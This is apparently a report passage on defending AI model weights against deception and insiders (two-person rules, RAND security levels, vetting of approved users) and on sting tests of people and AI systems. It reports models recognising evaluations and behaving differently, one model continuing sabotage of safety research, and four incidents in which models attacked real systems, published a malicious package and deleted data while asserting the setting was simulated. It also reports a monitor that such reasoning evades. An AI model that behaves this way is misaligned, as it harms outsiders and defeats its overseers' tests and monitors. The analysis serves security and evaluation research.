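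The caller may want the engineer's login. Many companies protect logins with a password and a one-time code sent by text message, but the caller can ask for both and type them into the real site. RAND mentions a criminal service, reportedly sold for $400 a month, that gets past such codes. A hardware security key resists this because it produces a cryptographic signature tied to the site's address. A signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one, and the engineer has no code to read out. The caller can still persuade the engineer to run a command. The caller can also ring the help desk, claim to have lost the key and ask staff to register a new one, so replacing a key needs as much protection as using one.

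The engineer could also hang up and call IT support on the number in the company directory. An attacker would then have to control two communication channels instead of one. The check fails if the attacker supplied the second channel, as happened in the attack on the Axios library. An AI agent with access to a company's internal chat could likewise make a request under one name and confirm it under another. The person checking therefore has to choose the channel, using contact details that the requester cannot edit.

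Experts told RAND that a few people in operations or legal departments may hold "break glass" access for emergencies, which can include every relevant encryption key. Some of these people know little about technology, and an attacker who deceived one of them could bypass most of the other defences.

### Two people and the causes they share

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one for model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then times out.

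Suppose a deception works on any one employee 2% of the time. If two employees judge the request independently, the deception works on both in 0.04% of attempts (0.02 × 0.02), or one in 2,500.

Colleagues are rarely that independent. Suppose that one in ten successful deceptions works on both people at once because of something they share. These shared deceptions succeed in 10% of 2%, or 0.2%, of attempts. Each person also has a separate 1.8% chance of being deceived, and the two separate failures coincide in 0.018 × 0.018, or about 0.03%, of attempts. If p is the chance of deceiving one person and β is the fraction of deceptions that work on both, the total is:

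βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.2% + 0.03% ≈ 0.23%

Reliability engineers use the same formula, the beta-factor model, for backup machines that a single flood could disable together. Here the shared causes account for 86% of the remaining risk. The table also shows the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts.

| Who must approve | Chance per attempt | Chance over 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 2% | 99.8% |
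| Two people, fully independent | 0.04% | 11% |
| Two people, 10% of deceptions shared | 0.23% | 50% |
| Three people, 10% of deceptions shared | 0.20% | 45% |
| Two people, 5% of deceptions shared | 0.14% | 34% |

A third approver adds little, because in this model whatever deceives the first two together also deceives the third. Halving the shared fraction reduces the risk by about two-fifths. The percentages are illustrative. They also ignore the chance that the second person will report the attempt, which is a large part of that person's value.

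When both people in a two-person approval are deceived, the most common reason is probably that the first person convinces the second. A deceived engineer who asks a colleague for approval is sincere, knows the work and has a good reputation, so the colleague hears the attacker's story from someone they have reason to trust. The colleague is more likely to catch the deception if the rules require them to look at the original request as well as the engineer's account of it.

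Two approvers who report to the same manager both have reason to do what that manager wants, so an impostor posing as the manager can influence both. An approver from another department has less reason to comply. For its higher levels of protection, RAND recommends giving the security team a veto over decisions that weaken security. It also recommends telling employees where to report suspicious access, including the FBI if a senior member of the organisation is involved.

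A deadline can make both approvers careless at the same time. RAND suggests requiring a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a proposed change to the code that controls access to the weights. This is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight, but it also makes false urgency much less useful.

A shared AI adviser is the newest way that several approvers can be deceived at once. By May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. That use is reasonable, but if two approvers of a serious request both rely on the same model's summary, their approvals are not independent, and an attacker can deceive both by deceiving the model. If the request comes from a related model under test, the adviser might also share that model's blind spots. At least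 one approver should therefore read the request without AI help.

### Limits on copying and on suppliers

Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. In RAND's example, up to 50 approved researchers may each output one gigabyte a month. A thief using one researcher's account would then need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model.

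Malicious software on all 50 researchers' machines could take the same model in 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the data or less, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. At a tenth, the theft would take two months. The allowance is therefore excellent protection against the deception of one researcher, but much weaker against anything that affects all of them.

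A software limit also depends on whoever can change the setting. RAND's stricter version builds the limit into the hardware, for example with cables that carry little data, and caps all output at about 5% of the weights' size per year. A full copy would take about 20 years, and to take one faster, an attacker would have to persuade someone to replace a cable. Some experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The limits don't protect technical know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

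Suppliers' access needs to be narrow for the same reason employees' access does, but the developer has less control over suppliers. In the breach of the retailer Target, attackers entered through a heating and ventilation contractor's connection and reached customer data. RAND recommends that no outside service have access to the weights, and that any supplier able to reach other sensitive material be as secure as the developer. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders. The Mythos Preview case suggests that a supplier's system must also check which model each login may use.

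### What RAND's security levels require

RAND groups its recommendations into five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds against deceived or disloyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login codes by text message or app, and basic training |
| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Hardware security keys, and simulated phishing |
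| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or an insider | Two approvals for changes to sensitive code, no permanent access, and regular screening |
| 4 | A routine state operation with 100 people and $10 million | A 24-hour wait before code changes, and output limits built into hardware |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Supervision of everyone who enters, and a completely isolated network |

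RAND's scale covers social engineering from its lowest level but explicitly leaves insider threats out of level 2, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore fully meet level 2 and still be open to theft by any employee with access.

RAND's level 3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed even more about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

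In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve at that time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a level 5 standard for data centres that is designed to reduce productivity as little as possible. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a wider project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. It lists insiders and supply chains alongside digital and physical security. The standard gives developers a target, but it does not show that anyone has reached level 5.

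To protect technical know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, so that an employee who is deceived, or whom a foreign state has planted, can reveal only one area of research. Their level 3 includes permissions granted only when needed, and their level 4 requires two people for the most sensitive material. Level 4 also includes compulsory holidays and changes of duty, because irregularities may surface when the usual person is away. This precaution would also be useful for staff who supervise an AI system, because a replacement who has not spent months reading its output may question a request that the regular supervisor has come to regard as normal.

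### Company commitments and legal duties

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 new security controls, including the two-person rule and early limits on outgoing data. It listed phishing and the coercion of employees among the attacks it had considered. The controls were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state or state attackers. An attack that gets an engineer to hand over a file might therefore be in scope if a criminal gang was responsible but out of scope if a foreign intelligence service was.

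Anthropic's list of attackers also contains only people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach, which is to treat the AI system itself as an untrusted insider and restrict its access accordingly. They also want researchers to work through secure interfaces, so that fewer people can access the weights without someone else's agreement. They mention that an AI system might recruit a malicious outsider to help it copy its own weights, in which case a developer would need defences against both. They call the approach exploratory, so the paper is better evidence of what Google DeepMind thinks necessary than of what it has installed.

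Public evidence that companies keep such commitments is thin. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, and that it held several certifications, some of which required outside audits. Auditors who examined its early design had suggested important improvements. Anthropic also candidly listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. An attacker would look for those exceptions. A certificate can show that a company has an approval process, but not whether the second person ever refuses, and Anthropic gave no figures for refusals. These were the arrangements in May 2025, and Anthropic has released much more capable models since.

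The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. The code also names social engineering, but the measure it suggests, filtering email for phishing, would not stop a telephone call or a plausible request from a model under test. Its provisions on insider threats are broader. They include background checks and cover models that might copy themselves out or sabotage the developer's work. Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders see much less than the regulator does.

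California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers insiders, but the law doesn't mention social engineering or prescribe measures such as a two-person rule. A developer must follow its published framework or risk state penalties, so the strength of this duty depends largely on what the developer chose to write.

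SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, which might happen months later or never become known. Developers must also report an incident if a model deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. However, they have to notice the deception before they can report it.

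### Admitting vetted users

A developer that offers a less restricted model to selected customers has to decide whom to believe. In 2025, Anthropic said it would relax certain safeguards for organisations it had an established relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. Someone using a false identity could get past each of these checks in a different way.

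| What the developer checks | What could defeat the check | What might expose the deception |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation is legitimate | A real company's stolen identity, or a registered shell company | A call to a number from an independent source |
| Its security is adequate | False answers on a form | An inspection |
| It has followed the rules | A hijacked account, or months of harmless use | A sudden change in how the account is used |
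| It has an established relationship | Control of a known customer's email | A conversation with a contact the developer already knows |

An identity check can confirm that a person exists without confirming that the applicant is that person, as KnowBe4 discovered. A second reviewer helps only if the two use different evidence, because a convincing fake website can deceive both. One reviewer could study the application while the other contacts the organisation independently.

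Approval should also be narrow, so that someone who lies successfully gains less. Shah and colleagues propose restricting dangerous capabilities to particular uses as well as to vetted groups. In Anthropic's test of its cybersecurity programme, far fewer attacks succeeded with the lowest tier of approval than with the next one, so putting an applicant in the lowest tier greatly limits the damage if approving them was a mistake. Requiring each named user to log in with a hardware key would make it harder for an approved organisation's staff to share access with outsiders.

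Anthropic monitors approved users and can switch the safeguards back on. This protects against an impostor who behaves suspiciously, but it may be too late if the impostor needs only one answer. Stricter vetting can exclude genuine applicants with no track record, such as a small hospital or a new security firm, and still admit a patient impostor who has built one. Covert test applications could measure how often reviewers admit impostors, but developers would also need to count the genuine applicants they turn away.

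### What the restrictions cost

Delay is the most immediate drawback of requiring a second approver. If a second person spends five minutes on each of an agent's ten daily requests, the checks take 50 minutes a day, and an approver watching several agents will soon stop reading carefully. A two-person rule for everything can therefore become a formality. Organisations can reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse, such as copying weights or opening a network connection, and let one person approve the rest. RAND also argues that secure interfaces can reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because they let researchers do most of their work without being able to copy the weights.

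Restrictions can also make colleagues suspicious of one another. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include surveillance of staff, reports on personal relationships, limits on foreign travel and reviews of social media posts. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures were costly but necessary for strong security, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified them. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of removing information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This finding supports giving staff an easy way to report concerns, though it doesn't show how many innocent employees behave the same way. An employee who fears an accusation may also hide a mistake that the security team urgently needs to know about.

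A two-person rule can be less hurtful than surveillance because it applies to everyone without singling anyone out as a suspect. It also protects honest staff, since an attacker has less reason to threaten or bribe an engineer who cannot open the system alone. The rule works only if managers treat a refused request as normal, even when the request was their own.

The harm to outside scrutiny is harder to remove. The compartments and confidentiality agreements that protect secrets from theft also keep evidence of danger from independent researchers, and sometimes from the company's own safety staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks. Outside testers can question a model without holding its weights, but RAND acknowledges that much of the software for studying a model's internal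 workings needs full access to them. RAND suggests an isolated room where researchers can examine the weights freely but carry no electronic devices in or out. Independent researchers could work there too, if the developer agreed.

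## Sting operations and what they cannot show

A developer with strict rules still does not know whether its staff will follow them when somebody lies convincingly. It can find out with a sting operation, which gives a person, an organisation or an AI system a staged opportunity to fail or misbehave, without revealing that it is staged.

A sting on staff tests what one person decides at one moment. The usual example is simulated phishing, but a company could also have a stranger ring the help desk or offer an engineer a bribe. A sting on a vetting system, such as a false application to a programme for approved users, tests the rules as well as the people who apply them, because an official can follow every rule and still approve an impostor. In a sting on an AI system, testers invent a situation in which the model could break a rule, for example by using a password it finds, and record what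 it does. They can repeat the test thousands of times on fresh copies of the model, which, unlike an engineer, have no memory of earlier tests, though the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

### False applicants for radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly run stings on the system that vets buyers of radioactive material. American hospitals and construction companies use this material in machines and gauges, but a terrorist could scatter it with explosives in a "dirty bomb". Buyers therefore need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that regulates the material under an agreement with the NRC. An international scale ranks quantities by danger. Category 1 is the most dangerous, and category 3 is enough to permanently injure somebody who handles it.

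*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how GAO invented two companies to apply for licences. An NRC examiner telephoned one company to ask for corrections to its application, and it had its licence within four weeks. Nobody from the NRC visited the company, which had no premises. The investigators altered the licence, and two suppliers agreed to ship more machines than the NRC had approved. The other company applied to a state, and GAO withdrew that application because the state's examiner wanted to inspect the company's office first.

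The NRC suspended licensing while it looked for a remedy. The NRC (2007) promised to visit every new applicant for such material or require them to attend in person. It also disputed the danger, saying that the bomb GAO imagined would have exposed people to about as much radiation as a CAT scan. Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reports that the sting had been so easy partly because the NRC had published its procedure, which meant the investigators knew every step it would take.

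For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies and leased an empty space for each. Officials' questions during site visits ended two of the applications. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining important parts of their story. GAO used the resulting licence to obtain promises of enough material to make up a category 2 quantity. A compulsory visit evidently helps only if the official is prepared to doubt what the applicant says.

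In its next investigation, GAO used a forged licence instead of applying for one. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how investigators bought category 3 quantities from two American vendors, then refused delivery so that the material went straight back. The fault lay mainly in the rules, which allowed vendors to rely on a copy of the buyer's licence. A foreign vendor contacted the state regulator, although no US rule required it to and it could have lost a sale by doing so. The regulator recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase.

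GAO asked the NRC, as it had in 2016, to make vendors check every category 3 licence with the regulator. The NRC's commissioners split two to two on a draft rule in March 2024, and GAO had recorded no further action by March 2026.

### Orders for influenza DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous organism. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) describe a covert test of these checks in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the buyer used a false name, had no record of influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation with no laboratory.

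Of 38 companies, 36 shipped the influenza fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for proof of authorisation, and it did so because the researchers had also ordered DNA for the toxin ricin. It sent the influenza fragments without comment. Some weeks after law enforcement officers were due to have spoken to every company, the researchers ordered again from eight of the American companies, and all eight shipped.

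The screening software may not have failed in all 36 cases. Several companies told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them anyway, because the fragments were legal and a delay would send customers to less careful competitors. The sting could not show which companies had missed the danger and which had seen it and sold anyway. Better software would help only the first group, while the second needs a law that also binds its competitors. Edison and colleagues report that when France publicised such a law in 2024, many more companies that served French researchers adopted screening tools.

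| Sting | Attempts | Successes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for radioactive material, 2007 | 2 | 1 | The NRC suspended licensing and promised to meet every new applicant. |
| Applications for radioactive material, 2016 | 3 | 1 | The NRC retrained officials, and in 2019 it required site visits to all unknown applicants. |
| Purchases from American vendors, 2021–22 | 2 | 2 | A stricter rule failed on a tied vote. |
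| Orders for influenza DNA, 2023 | 38 | 36 | Some screening companies promised updates, but all eight DNA companies shipped on the retest. |

A developer could test its own programme for approved users in the same way, by having invented companies apply for a less restricted model. No AI developer appears to have published such a test. A handful of applications would reveal very little about how often impostors get in. For example, GAO's one success in three attempts in 2016 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from about 1% to 90%.

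### What 300 clean tests prove

AI systems are much easier to test in large numbers, but even a long run of good behaviour doesn't rule out many failures. Suppose a model passes 300 independent stings. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. For n tests without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

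A failure rate of 1% means 100 failures in 10,000 real occasions. A thousand copies of an agent, each making ten requests a day, would reach that number of occasions in one day. Testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails no more than once in 10,000 occasions.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognises 90% of the 300 tests and behaves well in those, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%.

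| Share of 300 tests that the model recognises | Tests that count | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 real occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 90% | 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3 | 63% | 6,300 |

The last row uses the full formula because the shortcut is inaccurate when there are very few tests. Testers who do not know how many of the tests the model recognised as such cannot tell which row applies. The tests must also differ from one another. Three hundred versions of the same story about an unlocked file might reveal little more than ten.

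UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* comes close to this example. The institute put four of Anthropic's models through 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of the models sabotaged the research on its own initiative. If every scenario was a valid test, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1%. But all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. They may or may not have noticed the difference while working, so the number of valid tests is unknown.

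The same four models took a second test, in which the record of earlier work showed that someone had already begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, two of the others did so in 3 to 4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview's clean result in the first test therefore did not predict its behavior in a closely related situation.

### Models that recognise tests

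Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become common. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones within months.

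A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative results for a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's behaviour. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

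Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) compares six OpenAI models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in roughly similar real work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of test runs, and all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use. They succeeded in 61% of the runs where they correctly guessed what was being measured, but in only 23% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

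Some testers have concluded that they cannot interpret their own results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, the number of runs in which a model mentions a test is only a minimum for the number in which it recognises one.

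More realistic scenarios help, but later models may recognize a test that earlier ones did not. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to suppress this recognition. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved as it did with real users. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers rarely have.

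### Limits that a perfect disguise would leave

Even if nobody could recognise a sting, its results would apply only to attackers no more skilled than the testers. In 2016, GAO's investigators did not try to make their empty offices look like working businesses. The two failed applications show that officials could detect a crude deception, but a better-funded impostor might have satisfied them. Similarly, a developer can test its engineers with the most persuasive model available, but not with a more persuasive future model, which is the case that matters most for the argument about containment.

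A patient adversary can also let small opportunities pass. A planted employee who wants the model weights has no reason to risk the job for a stray password, and would pass any number of minor tests. A model with a long-term aim could behave the same way. Testers would have to offer something the adversary wants enough to take the risk, and they often cannot do so safely. GAO abandoned a test of customs checks partly because some foreign sellers would not use the shipper it had approved, so it couldn't guarantee that the material would stay secure. A developer would be just as reluctant to leave real weights where a model could send them out.

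Finally, testers can stage only the temptations they think of. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The two conditions then occurred together by accident.

### Models that took reality for a test

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. In each, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. But a configuration error gave the model internet access.

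| Model | What it did | What it made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. | It kept stating that the internet was simulated. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. | It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. |
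| An internal research model | It broke into outsiders' accounts. | It decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth. |

Anthropic at first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the evidence of what they had said. Further experiments on Mythos 5 gave it good reason to doubt those claims. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps.

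The researchers also added signs that the target was real to the record and let the model continue from there. When they added these signs shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live computer on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

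When a model misbehaves in an evaluation, the fact that it thought it was being tested is reassuring only if it can reliably tell tests from reality. People often offer this reassurance on the grounds that the model knew nobody could get hurt and would otherwise have behaved properly. But if a model mistook one real occasion in 100 for a simulation, and did harm in 30% of the situations it considered simulated, it would do harm 30 times in 10,000 real occasions, even if it never did so when it recognised that the situation was real. The one in 100 is invented, but the 30% is close to the rate for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where both did severe harm only after stating that the situation was simulated. Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

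The same phrase also fails as an excuse. It doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which had identified the company as real. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence against its stated belief and never checked it systematically, even though it was about to do something that would be a crime in the real world. Nobody would excuse a guard who injured a visitor after assuming, without checking, that the visitor was an actor in a drill. The people who ran the exercises share the blame, since they told the models something false and didn't list the permitted targets. Their mistake gave the models the opportunity to do harm, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued after stating that the target might be real.

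Testers therefore face two opposite errors, and one model can make both. It may behave better than usual if it believes that somebody is grading its conduct, and worse if it believes that nothing is real and only the result counts. The second error also occurred in the UK institute's incident of July 2026, when the Mythos 5 agent treated a real maintainer as simulated. A model is safe against both errors only if its conduct does not depend on whether it thinks the situation is real, so a good test would vary how real the situation looks and check that the behaviour stays the same.

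### What stings are good for

Stings are much better at finding flaws than at proving their absence. In 2016, GAO needed only one licence to show that an impostor could obtain one, and the small sample and the investigators' modest skill don't weaken that conclusion. Failures by AI systems need more careful interpretation, because a model may have behaved badly only because it correctly identified a crude simulation. But since the four incidents, developers can no longer assume that such behaviour will stay inside simulations.

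A sting also tests detection. GAO's failed purchase from the foreign vendor tested a chain of people, from a salesperson who had doubts to a state official and the FBI, and the chain worked. An AI developer could stage an alarm at night and measure how long its staff take to stop a run. It can also test its automatic monitors. The monitor that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic ran it on the record of the incident, and about half without the reasoning. It would have been better to discover this weakness through a staged incident than a real one.

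The possibility of a sting may deter people who knowingly break rules. Suppose that a share s of all bribe offers are stings, that taking a real bribe brings a gain G, and that taking a staged one brings a loss L. An employee who weighs the two will refuse if:

s × L > (1 − s) × G

If one bribe offer in ten is staged, the loss from being caught must be more than nine times the bribe to deter an employee from accepting. Dismissal and prosecution are easily that large a loss compared with a bribe of a few thousand dollars, but perhaps not compared with what a foreign state could pay. The threat of a sting cannot keep an honest employee from being deceived, because that employee does not know there is anything to refuse.

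Uncertainty can deter attackers as well. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that screening by about 80% of DNA companies would meaningfully reduce the risk if outsiders did not know which ones screened. The argument is plausible but does not establish how many attackers would give up. Uncertainty deters an AI system only if the system expects misbehaviour in a test to have consequences. Fable 5.2 seems to have behaved better when it knew that somebody was measuring its conduct, but Mythos 5 treated the possibility that it was in a simulation as permission to misbehave.

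### The cost to trust

Employees who discover that a colleague's desperate plea or a friendly stranger's offer was a test may feel their employer has made fools of them. They may become slower to help real colleagues and less willing to admit real mistakes. They may also start to treat strange events as drills, the same error Mythos 5 made. A company can reduce this harm by telling staff that stings take place, without saying when, and by using failures to change procedures instead of punishing individuals. The NRC responded this way in 2016 by retraining officials in general.

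Part of the burden of a sting on a vetting system falls on genuine applicants, who have to wait while officials visit and question them. Criminals can also learn about a weakness from a published report. GAO left sensitive details out of its public report in 2022, and Edison and colleagues gave companies more than 90 days' private notice. But secrecy removes the pressure to act, and GAO's experience suggests that even publicized failures can go uncorrected for years.

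The drawback of testing AI systems this way is that they learn to expect deception. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Each invented emergency adds to the evidence that the people and companies in a model's instructions do not exist. This could weaken one of the few measures that worked in the replays, telling Mythos 5 plainly that it had reached a real computer, because a model that had often read such statements in staged tests would have less reason to believe a true one.

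A developer could avoid this by never falsifying one kind of message and signing it cryptographically so that neither an attacker nor another agent can forge it. The developer would have to reserve this message for rare occasions, such as ordering a model to stop, because if it accompanied all real work, a model could recognize every test by the message's absence.
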